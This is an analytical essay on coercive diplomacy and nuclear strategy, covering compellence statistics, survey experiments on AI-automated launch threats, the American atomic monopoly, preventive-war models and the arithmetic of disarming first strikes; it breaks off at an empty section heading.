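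The political scientist Todd Sechser compiled a dataset to test what makes these threats succeed, which he presents in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011). It contains 210 episodes in which a state explicitly demanded that another make a material change to the status quo and threatened force if it refused. The target complied fully in 87 of them, or 41.4%. *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025) puts the historical success rate of compellence at 35%.

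| State making the threat | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Had higher military spending than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Had lower military spending than the target | 47 | 59.6% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18.2% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Mobilised troops or made a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| Made no show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

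In these figures, success correlates positively with military action in support of a threat, but negatively with superior strength. For example, Cebul cites Art and Cronin's review of 15 prominent cases of American coercive diplomacy, which found more failures than qualified successes and no complete successes.

Sechser counts a threat as failed when the target refuses to comply, even if the state that made the threat then wins by force. The American threat against Iraq counts as a failure because Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, although the United States and its allies then drove the Iraqi army out. Sechser records such outcomes separately, as compulsion. The table therefore measures how often strong states get their way without fighting. In many of the other cases, they may still get their way by brute force.

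In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Sechser attributes the failures to targets' fear of further demands. A state that gives in to a stronger neighbour acquires a reputation for weakness, which may invite more demands. The stronger state could compensate by demanding less or offering something in return. But to do so it has to know how much the target fears for its reputation, and Sechser argues that military strength makes this harder to judge.

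In Sechser's model in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, a target may fight over a demand that it would have accepted if it had expected no others. To illustrate, suppose that a province is worth 100 to both sides, the coercer would win a war for it half the time, and the harm from fighting would be 20 for a weakly resolved target and 10 for a tough one. The weak target expects 30 from a war, so it will give up as much as 70 to avoid one. The tough target will give up only 60. Now suppose that there is an even chance of a second dispute over something else worth 100. If the weak target gives in the first time, the coercer will recognise its weakness and demand 70 again. If it fights, the coercer will take it for a tough target and demand only 60. An even chance of saving 10 is worth 5, so the weak target will now give up no more than 65 in the first dispute.

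This problem is serious for a state that is far stronger than its rivals, because it can always make further demands. Sechser concludes that coercers need to make their promises of restraint believable, as well as their threats. According to Brown University's summary of *The Art of Coercion*, Reid Pauly calls a related difficulty the "assurance dilemma". The more believable a threat is, the less believable the promise not to carry it out if the target complies. A state that could disarm its opponent at any time may be especially hard to trust, so preparing for brute force can make coercion less effective.

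The main objection is that a high failure rate may only mean that strong states ask for more. Sechser's own model supports this reading. If a war would cost the coercer 20 in the example above, it will risk demanding the larger amount whenever it thinks the chance of facing a tough target is below 25%. Suppose the coercer becomes stronger, so that it would win 60% of the time, its own costs halve, and the target's costs rise by half. It will now take that risk whenever it thinks the chance is below 37.5%. If every chance of facing a tough target is equally likely beforehand, as Sechser assumes, its first threats fail about 7% of the time instead of 3%. The stronger state fails more often because it loses less when a threat fails, but it is still better off, since even the demand that every target would accept has risen from 60 to 75.

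The Soviet demands on Finland in 1939 fit this pattern. Stalin wanted territory and bases to protect Leningrad, and he passed up several chances to accept Finnish counteroffers because he believed Finland would not dare to resist. The war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and Finland ceded more territory than he had originally demanded. Although his threat failed, it would be hard to argue from this that his strength was useless to him.

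We can't tell from Sechser's figures which explanation is right, because they compare two variables at a time and don't hold the size of the demand constant. They also include ultimatums from states that may have wanted a refusal as a pretext for war, and leave out targets that gave way before an explicit demand. Sechser thinks this omission is less of a problem for compellence than for deterrence, because it is hard to hint at a specific demand. The nuclear result is more uncertain, since it rests on only 33 threats. Sechser acknowledges that a study by Beardsley and Asal found that states with nuclear superiority tend to win crises more often. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, Beardsley questions whether some findings depend on which state counts as the challenger, citing the Cuban missile crisis. It seems safe to conclude that strength doesn't guarantee compliance, but not that it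 makes coercion less profitable.

### Handing the threat to a machine

A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would probably bring devastating retaliation. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz argue that a government could make such a threat more believable by letting a computer decide when to launch. A computer does not fear retaliation unless its programmers give it some equivalent, so turning on the system would be like throwing the steering wheel out of the car. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, to guarantee retaliation, but Schwartz and Horowitz worry that an aggressor could use automation to protect a conquest.

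*Delegating Destruction* (2026) reports three survey experiments that tested the idea. The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, an artificial intelligence system will launch automatically if it detects the NATO attack. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the threat is in operation.

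The first experiment, in September 2023, randomly assigned 800 British citizens to one of the two versions. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance that Russia would carry it out 12.3 percentage points higher. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing Putin's red line (20% compared with 10.9%). However, between 42% and 47% of respondents still supported crossing it. Automation also raised respondents' estimates of the chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 points.

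A second experiment, on about 1,060 citizens in February 2024, left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Respondents again found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz presented both versions, in random order, to 117 Members of Parliament. The MPs were about 9 points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated, although they put the chance of a Russian launch at about 39% in either case. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that MPs found both explicit threats more credible and effective than an ambiguous one. This finding agrees with Schelling's point about loopholes, but it doesn't show that closing them requires automation.

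The MPs' answers don't fit the theory well. In Chicken, Blue swerves because it is sure that Red can't, whereas the MPs became more willing to back down without thinking a launch any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Both explanations seem plausible, but the experiments can't distinguish between them. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the changes in opinion, of 9 to 13 points, as "meaningful but modest".

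The scenario also removes the hardest part of a real commitment, which is proving that it exists. A government would be very unlikely to show an enemy the source code of its launch system, because the enemy might find a weakness in it. If automation gave an advantage in a crisis, governments would also have a reason to pretend that they had automated. Schwartz and Horowitz concede both points, but argue that even a reasonable chance that the system is on might make an opponent consider backing down.

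Schwartz and Horowitz oppose building such systems, citing the dangers of malfunction, hacking, escalation and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a computer's conclusions too much. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be an error and didn't pass it on. They warn that the next person in his position might trust the machine. Modern machine learning could make errors harder to anticipate, since its reasoning is opaque and there is very little data on nuclear war to train it on.

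An automatic launch system would also give the opposing government a strong reason to attack the system itself, because that government can't frighten a computer or negotiate with it during a crisis. The government can give way or gamble that the threat is a bluff, but if it can reach the computer, the sensors or the missiles, it may prefer to disable them before they can fire.

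## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

A government that could disable an enemy's missiles before they fired would have little need to bargain over them. From 1945 to 1949 the United States seemed to be in an even better position, because its main rival, the Soviet Union, had no atomic weapons. Some prominent people wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union, or threaten to, before this advantage ended. President Harry Truman's government did neither, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. If Truman's government held back only because it had too few bombs, a state with a larger lead might act differently.

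### A small and secret arsenal

Hardly anyone knew how large the American advantage was. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the principal author of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. McMahon asked whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs", and said only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew.

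The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official count. Gartner's series in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* is higher in every year. The two series may cover different things, such as finished weapons and sets of parts.

| Year | Weapons in the stockpile (official) | Weapons built that year (official) | Weapons in the stockpile (Gartner) |
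|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 369 |

In both series, most of the arsenal dates from the last two years of the monopoly. Before that, the plutonium reactors had technical trouble, and the early bomb designs wasted material. When the new Atomic Energy Commission took stock in April 1947, it probably had enough parts for seven bombs, none of them assembled.

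In September 1945, Army Air Forces planners estimated that the country needed at least 123 atomic bombs and ideally 466. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, replied that their number was excessive. The official stockpile did not pass even the lower figure until 1949. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, contends that all Cold War weapon numbers were arbitrary, so the shortfall may not mean much.

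Aircraft were scarce too. At first, only a modified B-29 bomber could deliver an atomic bomb, and it carried one at a time. According to Air & Space Magazine's *How B-29 Crews Trained to Drop the Bomb*, mechanics spent 6,000 hours on the first conversion, turning two 12-foot bomb bays into a single 33-foot bay, and the programme produced 65 of these bombers in all. At the end of 1947, Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, had 319 B-29s in eleven groups, but only two groups were fully operational, and only one of those had aircraft that could carry atomic bombs. By January 1949, according to the military history website Weapons and Warfare, further conversions and the arrival of the newer B-50 had brought the number of suitable aircraft to more than 120, and there were six teams to assemble the bombs.

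The crews were not very accurate. In early 1947, the few that practised radar bombing over Fort Worth and Kansas City had average errors of between 2,600 and 4,440 feet, even without enemy fire. In January 1949, Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio. By his account, not one aircraft completed the mission as planned.

### What an atomic offensive would have achieved

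In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff what their planned bombing campaign would do to the Soviet Union. They gave the question to a committee of two officers from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. The war plan, TROJAN, was for a war that the Soviet Union had started. It opened with about 30 days of attacks, mainly with atomic bombs, on 70 urban areas. According to the historian David Rosenberg, the plan called for 133 atomic bombs, but the stockpile at the end of 1948 was 50.

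In May 1949, Harmon, Rice and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, expected the attacks to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, though not permanently. The attacks would kill as many as 2.7 million of the 28 million people living in the 70 cities and injure or otherwise harm another 4 million. Oil refining would suffer most, and aviation fuel would soon run short.

The committee did not think the bombing alone would make the Soviet government surrender or seriously weaken its hold on the population, and it expected most Soviet people to become more willing to fight. The Second World War supports this judgement, since it killed roughly ten times as many Soviet citizens without bringing down their government. The committee also did not expect the bombing to seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East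 and the Far East. The army would weaken later, as fuel and equipment ran out, but the committee could not say when, because it had limited reliable information about how much the Soviet Union had stored.

These estimates also assumed that every bomb would reach its target, because the Joint Chiefs were separately studying the bombers' chances of getting through. Harmon and colleagues also assumed that half the bombs would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point, which was close to the best accuracy that crews had achieved over Kansas City.

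Even so, the committee strongly favoured using the bomb early in any war, because only the bomb could do serious damage to Soviet war industry quickly, and using it would help the other Allied forces and save many of their lives. The Joint Chiefs accepted most of the findings but treated the predictions about morale as informed opinion.

Six officers from rival services had agreed that the monopoly was a great military advantage but left the Soviet Union its most important option. The Soviet army could still overrun Western Europe, so the countries the United States most wanted to protect were in effect hostages. No number of bombs on Soviet factories would free them in the first weeks of a war.

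### The Berlin blockade

The first serious test of the monopoly came before the committee had met. In June 1948, the Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals into the western sectors of Berlin, even though the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. The United States had about fifty of them by the end of that year.

The United States and Britain responded by supplying the city from the air. In July, Truman also sent about 60 B-29s to British bases. Newspapers took them for atomic bombers, but none had been modified to carry an atomic bomb. Truman made no explicit atomic threat, and that month he refused to transfer custody of the atomic bombs from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to the armed forces.

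Soviet aircraft harassed the transport planes but did not try to shoot them down. The airlift supplied the city through the winter, while a Western counter-blockade kept goods out of the Soviet zone of Germany. The Soviet Union lifted the blockade on 12 May 1949, coincidentally the date on the Harmon committee's report.

The monopoly did not deter the Berlin blockade, and there is little reason to credit it with ending the blockade, since the airlift and the counter-blockade explain that well enough. It may have helped to protect the airlift. Stalin could have stopped the flights only by attacking American and British aircraft, and he knew that this might lead to nuclear war. But his country was still recovering from the last war, so he had reason to avoid another even without the bomb. In Schelling's terms, the bomb may have worked as a deterrent, but there is no good evidence that it compelled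 Stalin to do anything.

### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

By 1948 everyone involved expected the Soviet Union to build a bomb eventually. Unlike the blockade, this expectation created a motive for preventive war, which is war begun now because the opponent is expected to be stronger later. The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of this motive in 1995. Because war is destructive, there is always some division of whatever is in dispute that both sides would prefer to fighting. But a side that is growing stronger can't bind itself to keep to that division once it can demand more, so the declining side may choose to fight now.

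*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) calculates how large the shift in power has to be. Suppose two states are dividing something that yields a benefit of 1 every year. A war permanently destroys a fraction d of it, and the winner takes the rest. The rising state would win a war fought this year with probability p, and one fought in any later year with probability p + Δ.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) a year. If it waits, the rising state will from next year accept nothing less than it could expect from a war, which is (p + Δ)(1 − d). That leaves the declining state with at most 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d) a year. Fighting now gives it more when

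Δ(1 − d) > d.

If the declining state waits, it might also keep everything for the first year. The condition leaves out this gain, so it applies to states that care enough about the long run that one good year doesn't matter.

For example, suppose the declining state would win a war nine times in ten this year but only half the time later, and that a war would destroy a fifth of the benefits. Fighting now gives it 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year. If it waits, the rising state will insist on 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, leaving it 0.6, so the declining state attacks. The rising state expects only 0.08 from a war this year and would happily promise to take 0.2 forever, which would leave the declining state with 0.8. But both sides know the rising state would break that promise next year, when it could get 0.4 by fighting.

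If the war would instead destroy two fifths of the benefits, fighting now gives the declining state only 0.54, less than the 0.7 it would still have by waiting. The condition for fighting is equivalent to Δ > d/(1 − d). Because Δ is a change in probability, it cannot exceed 1, so a war that destroys half or more of what is at stake is never worth starting to prevent the shift in power. The speed of the shift also matters. A state that is losing ground slowly can keep a good share for years, and those years may be worth more to it than a war unless it values the distant future almost as much as the present.

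One difficulty with the theory is that the two sides could bargain over the cause of the shift. The United States tried this in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control all dangerous atomic activity, inspect every country and punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. Bargaining over the bomb ran into the same problem as bargaining over anything else, because each plan required the other side to give up its strength, or its chance of acquiring it, in return for a promise.

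Powell also describes a reason for war that doesn't depend on a broken promise. A state may prefer to fight if deterring an opponent indefinitely would consume more resources than it expects to lose by trying to eliminate the threat. This could apply even to an opponent that is no longer growing stronger.

### The case for an attack or an ultimatum

Von Neumann was one of the few scientists to favour preventive war. In *Life* magazine in February 1957, shortly after von Neumann's death, the journalist Clay Blair reported that he was saying in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The remark follows the logic of the commitment problem, in which every delay helps the rising side. It doesn't follow from his minimax theorem, because both countries stood to lose from a war and so were not in a zero-sum game. The Soviet Union already had the bomb in 1950, so von Neumann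 was arguing for an attack on a nuclear state.

Between 1945 and 1948, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued several times that the West should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. When newspapers reported his November 1948 speech as a call to attack, he complained that they had misrepresented him, and he later denied ever having supported preventive war. But in a 1959 BBC interview, he called the charge "entirely true". He said he had hoped the Soviet Union would give way, but "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

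Russell proposed coercion, whereas von Neumann's proposal was closer to brute force. Russell's ultimatum could work only if the Soviet government feared war more than inspection and, as in Sechser's model, did not expect further demands if it gave in. The attack von Neumann favored required enough bombs and knowledge of where to drop them.

Some officers thought the bombs would be enough. Groves argued early in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Days later Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a newspaper, "I can break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week." The White House disowned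 Matthews's speech, and the Air Force suspended Anderson.

### The Soviet test and the decision not to attack

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic device in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Nobody in Washington was expecting it so soon. In July, the Central Intelligence Agency had given mid-1953 as the most probable date. Modern War Institute describes how American and British weather aircraft picked up radioactive samples on paper filters over the following days and weeks. Some senior officials still would not believe that the monopoly had ended until they saw corroborating intelligence. (The same essay doubts that a rival's superintelligence would be as easy to detect.)

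The case for preventive war has a practical weakness, because a state may misjudge when its advantage will end. In Powell's model, both states know when power will shift. The American government mistakenly thought its monopoly would last about four more years, so even a president who meant to attack just before it ended would have waited too long.

The government's fullest answer to the advocates of war came in April 1950 in NSC-68, a secret review of strategy by officials from the State and Defense Departments. It considered a deliberate attack on the Soviet Union as one of four courses and rejected it for military, moral and political reasons. An atomic attack would be a powerful blow, but it probably would not make the Soviet government surrender, and Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Europe and Asia. A surprise attack would also be "repugnant to many Americans", responsibility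 for it would be "morally corrosive", and victory would do little to settle the conflict of ideas. NSC-68 instead recommended a large military build-up, accepting the long-term expense that is a possible motive for war in Powell's second argument. It still allowed for striking first if a Soviet attack was about to begin.

Truman told the public in a broadcast on 1 September 1950, "We do not believe in aggressive or preventive war." He called such wars a weapon of dictators.

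### Weakness or restraint

The case that the monopoly was too weak rests mostly on the shortage of bombs. Until some time in 1949, the United States had too few for even the first month of its own war plan. That plan targeted cities and industry to win a long war, not to disarm the Soviet Union. To stop the Soviet bomb for good, the United States would have had to find the laboratories, reactors and mines, and then keep the Soviet Union from rebuilding them in secret. This would probably have meant occupying a vast country or inspecting it by force, and the US Army had only ten divisions in 1950. The Harmon committee assumed perfect delivery of the bombs and still expected a Soviet advance into Western Europe, which suggests that more bombs alone would not have solved the problem.

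Other evidence points to restraint. Truman's government reduced the armed forces and left Strategic Air Command short of trained crews, whereas a government planning to exploit its monopoly would have tried to build an arsenal quickly. The United States was therefore weak partly by choice, although the reactor trouble would have slowed any president down. Truman also disliked the bomb. According to the diary of David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Truman told a meeting during the Berlin crisis that "this isn't a military weapon", because it was used to kill women, children and unarmed people. He ruled out starting a war with atomic bombs, but he had already used two against Japan, and in September 1948 he told his Secretary of Defense that he would use them again if he had to.

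The two explanations are hard to separate for the period before 1949 because both predict that the United States would not attack. Officials who believed that an attack would fail gave up nothing by calling it immoral. The years just after the monopoly are a better test. By 1953 the official stockpile had reached 1,169 weapons, almost seven times as many as in 1949, while the Soviet Union had far fewer and little ability to deliver them to American cities. The military case for attacking was in some ways stronger than during the monopoly. The government still refused to attack, and in 1954 President Dwight Eisenhower's National Security Council formally rejected preventive war.

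Restraint therefore probably mattered by the early 1950s, but even this test is imperfect, because the Soviet army could still invade Western Europe and Soviet bombers could by then have attacked its capitals with atomic bombs. For the years of the monopoly, American weakness seems the better explanation. A president without Truman's scruples could have killed millions of people with the arsenal of 1949, but he would still have had a Soviet army to fight in Europe and a bomb programme he didn't know how to find.

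## The disarming nuclear strike

By the mid-1950s, the Soviet Union had atomic weapons and bombers that could reach the United States, and American analysts began to ask what would happen if it attacked first. A disarming first strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's weapons before they can be used. This is brute force in Schelling's sense. A nuclear arsenal is unusually hard to remove by force because even if the attacker destroys nearly all of it, the remaining weapons may still destroy several of the attacker's cities.

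### Bombers on the ground

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, spent the early 1950s studying where the US Air Force should base its bombers. The Air Force planned to operate from overseas bases close to the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter and his colleagues found that a surprise attack on those bases could destroy much of the force before it took off.

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) drew the general lesson from this work that "to deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." Counting each side's weapons is therefore misleading, since a force that looks formidable in peacetime may not survive the first hour of a war. He wanted what strategists came to call a secure second strike, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation after absorbing a first strike.

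Most commentators at the time thought that both sides already had a deterrent. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that if the Soviet Union had ten thousand missiles and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, a Soviet attack would still be madness. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. He put a bomber's chance of surviving at about one in a million, even if the bombers were kept at ten separate sites in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater.

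Wohlstetter listed survival as only one of six hurdles for a retaliatory force. The force must also be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. If a weapon has an 80% chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles, including survival, it succeeds only about a third of the time. The attacker can also study all six hurdles and concentrate on the one where the force is weakest.

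The obvious remedies were less effective than they seemed. According to the public record, the average American bomber flew for 31 hours a month, or about 4% of the time, although many people believed that a third of the bombers were in the air and ready to fight at any moment. Spreading the bombers over more bases helped up to a point, but an extra base cost much more than the extra weapon the enemy needed to destroy it.

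Wohlstetter also rejected the idea that uncertainty would deter an attacker. The Americans didn't know how many missiles the Soviet Union had or how accurate they were, but Soviet planners did, and they could choose when to attack. His argument seems right about the attacker's own weapons but is less convincing about the victim's response, which the attacker can't rehearse.

### The arithmetic of survival

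Suppose a state has n weapons and an attack destroys each with probability q. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is qⁿ.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 20 survives | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 300 survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 36% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 82% | 37% | 5% |
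| 0.999 | 0.1 | 98% | 90% | 74% |

An attack that destroys 95% of its targets on average leaves about five of 100 nuclear weapons and almost never destroys them all, though the same rate would be a major success in most wars. To be 90% sure that none survive, the attacker has to reduce the average number of survivors to about 0.1. This is the one-front version of Colonel Blotto.

Larger arsenals make the standard even stricter. According to pimpale's blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a secret 1983 American study indicated that, under generous assumptions, a new, highly accurate missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. But even a 99.9% chance of destroying each silo would give only a one in four chance of destroying them all, and the Soviet Union also had missiles at sea.

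American planners seem to have accepted that they couldn't meet this standard. Blair and Chen (2006), in *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy*, report that the Pentagon required its commanders to be able to destroy 70 to 90% of the Soviet targets in each category, including nuclear forces. They argue that the planners regarded total success as unrealistic and did not deliberately pursue a disarming strike. To reach even the lower figure, the United States would have had to fire before Soviet weapons hit its own forces.

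The assumption of independence matters as much as the individual odds. If all 100 weapons depended on one switch, and the attacker had a 95% chance of turning it off, the average number of survivors would still be five, but the chance that none survived would be 95% instead of the 0.6% under independence.

Loss of command works much like this switch. A missile that survives is useless if nobody can order its crew to fire it. Suppose the attack again destroys each weapon with probability 0.95, but also has a 30% chance of cutting off every surviving weapon from anyone able to give the order. The average number of usable survivors falls only from 5 to 3.5, but the chance of no retaliation rises from 0.6% to about 30%. Blair and Chen consider an attack on the command system the only first strike that could plausibly prevent Russia from retaliating.

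A single flaw on the attacker's side can also cause many failures at once. A planner may believe that the chance of destroying each weapon is 0.999, when a flaw in the attacker's missiles or intelligence has reduced it to 0.95 for every target. If there is a one-in-five chance of such a flaw, the probability of complete success drops from 90% to about 73%. Tests of single missiles might not reveal the flaw, and nobody can test the whole attack.

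### Making the attacker search

An attacker can improve its odds against a fixed target by using more warheads. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (Press, 2023) estimates that a two-warhead attack on a Russian missile silo had a 79% chance of success in 1985 and has about a 96% chance today, because American missiles have become more accurate. If each warhead independently has an 80% chance of success, two give the 96% chance, and a third would raise it to 99.2%. For 100 silos, a third warhead per silo would raise the chance of destroying them all from about 2% to 45%.

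This method fails against a target whose position is unknown. If a missile launcher on a truck is equally likely to be at any of 1,000 places, and a warhead can destroy only what is at one of them, each warhead adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of destroying the launcher. The attacker would need 960 warheads to reach a 96% chance, which takes only two against a silo.

The commander of a submarine or launcher on patrol is therefore playing a mixed strategy, like the opponent who hid its rock in one of ten boxes. The commander may vary the route unpredictably, so the attacker can't work out the position in advance and has to search. A sighting also goes out of date while a missile is on its way, the same problem Isaacs's bomber had with the ship. In open country, the area the launcher might have reached grows with the square of the delay, so halving the delay leaves the attacker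 only a quarter of the area to cover.

Concealment protects a nuclear force only while the attacker's search fails, and during the Cold War American searches often succeeded. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue that the United States invested heavily in finding the Soviet forces meant to survive a first strike. They conclude that it tracked Soviet missile submarines and made progress in finding mobile missiles on land.

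Early Soviet submarines were so noisy that American listening devices on the seabed could hear them from far away, and quiet American submarines could then follow them. In *The Third Battle*, a history of the contest, Cote titles his chapter on 1960 to 1980 "the Happy Time". That period ended when the Soviet Union learned how badly it was doing. John Walker, an American naval officer, sold it secrets from the late 1960s until 1985. The Soviet navy built quieter submarines and kept many of its missile submarines close to home, where it could protect them. Cote uses the phrase "Acoustic Parity" in the title of his chapter on the 1980s.

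This history shows that a state can follow its mixed strategy faithfully and still be exposed, because the opponent has learned to see into the boxes. The hider may not know this, since the seeker has good reason to keep it secret. But following submarines in peacetime is easier than sinking them all at once. If ten submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each in time, it gets all ten only about 35% of the time. One surviving submarine may carry a dozen or more missiles.

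### The model of a strike on Russia

The political scientists Lieber and Press (2006) argued in *The End of MAD?* that the United States was close to being able to carry out a disarming strike against a major power. They wrote that the era of mutual assured destruction, in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked, was ending because American forces had improved while Russia's had decayed. By their count, Russia had 58% fewer intercontinental missiles and 80% fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union had in its last days.

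Lieber and Press tested the claim with a model of a surprise attack on Russia's long-range nuclear forces in peacetime. They used published figures for the numbers, explosive power, accuracy and reliability of American weapons to calculate how many Russian weapons would survive. In the model, Russia does not fire before the attack lands. Its mobile missiles are in their garrisons or visible to American satellites, and its submarines are in port or have American forces following them. No Russian long-range weapon survived in the model. Lieber and Press acknowledged that a strike on a Russian force already on alert would probably fail.

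The model's treatment of hiding was plausible because Russia could no longer afford to do much hiding. Russian missile submarines completed only three patrols in 2005. A submarine tied to a dock is as easy to find as a silo and much easier to destroy. Russia had the means to play a mixed strategy but, by Lieber and Press's account, at times hardly played one.

Podvig (2006), in *Speaking of nuclear primacy*, disputed much of the evidence. He pointed out that American forces had shrunk too, from 1,000 intercontinental missiles in 1990 to 500, and from 33 missile submarines to 14. He thought the Russian figures showed that both countries were reducing absurdly large arsenals. Lieber and Press replied that American weapons had become deadlier and had fewer targets to destroy. Arithmetic supports their point about targets. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each weapon has practically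 no chance of destroying all of them if there are 1,000, but more than a one-in-three chance if there are 100. Equal reductions can therefore make it easier for the side with more accurate weapons to disarm the other.

The assumption about mobile missiles is weaker. Experts with access to intelligence sources told Blair and Chen that Russia usually had one or two regiments of nine missiles each in the field. Russia had 291 of these missiles at the time. An attack that missed only one regiment would destroy 97% of them but leave nine to retaliate. Lieber and Press had heard from other experts that sometimes no mobile missiles were on patrol. Even if so, Blair and Chen found it absurd to imagine the United States waiting for such a day with no political reason to attack.

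Blair and Chen also doubted that the Americans could prepare the strike unnoticed. Arming the bombers alone would take up to three days, and Russia would be watching closely in any crisis serious enough for a president to consider an attack. Lieber and Press had checked what would happen if missiles were 20% less accurate in war than in peacetime tests, but published estimates of peacetime accuracy varied by 30% or more. After correcting for these problems, Blair and Chen expected between a handful and several tens of mobile weapons to survive.

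Lieber and Press's result seems sound for a surprise strike on an unprepared Russia. It is much weaker evidence about a crisis, when an American president would be most likely to want such a strike but Russia would also be most likely to be ready for it. Podvig makes the same objection, noting that Soviet and Russian planners always expected a period of tension during which they could disperse their forces. Lieber and Press replied that he had not refuted their claim about the peacetime force, and that his own unpublished work reached a similar conclusion.

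### How many survivors are enough

Whether a few surviving weapons would deter an attack depends on how many cities the attacker is willing to lose. Tom Sauer, one of the critics in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), argues that one accurate and invulnerable weapon is enough, because he can hardly imagine a dispute for which the United States would accept the certain loss of a major city. On this view, the attacker must reach the last row of the table, and cutting the surviving weapons from 20 to 2 gains it almost nothing. Press calls people who hold this view optimists. Pessimists answer that deterrence has to work against a desperate enemy in the middle of a war, when losing two cities may look better than losing fifty.

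Governments have mostly sided with the pessimists when designing their own forces, but for decades China was the exception. According to Sauer, it had between 80 and 130 nuclear weapons, about 30 of them usable at intercontinental range, and it accepted this imbalance from the 1960s. Blair and Chen took China's calm as evidence that the theoretical ability to disarm an opponent has no practical value. They made a similar argument about Russia, whose forces had been just as vulnerable in the early 1990s without causing an arms race or a nuclear crisis.

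That was a mild test, because relations between Washington and Moscow were unusually good in the 1990s. Press writes that China later began to build a force that could be sure of retaliating, as it became more powerful and more active abroad. Its earlier restraint may therefore have been due more to its circumstances than to vulnerability being unimportant.

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) extended their argument from Russia's decline to technology in general. States have protected their weapons mainly by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, and by concealing them. Better accuracy has undermined hardening, and better sensors are undermining concealment. Press lists drones, underwater vehicles, radar satellites and computers that can sort through the results, and he expects artificial intelligence to help the searchers further. Lieber and Press recommend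 that the United States improve its ability to destroy enemy weapons and avoid cutting its own arsenal.

The case that hardening is losing its value is stronger than the case that concealment is, because silos can't adapt to more accurate missiles the way a submarine force can adapt to better sensors. *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019) includes the objection that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. A letter published by the American Physical Society argues more broadly that better search technology doesn't establish that the searchers will win, because hiders will also get new technology, including ways to jam sensor networks and attack satellites. The Soviet submarine force lost its concealment and then regained much of it, which suggests that neither side's advantage is permanent.

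### Firing before the warheads land

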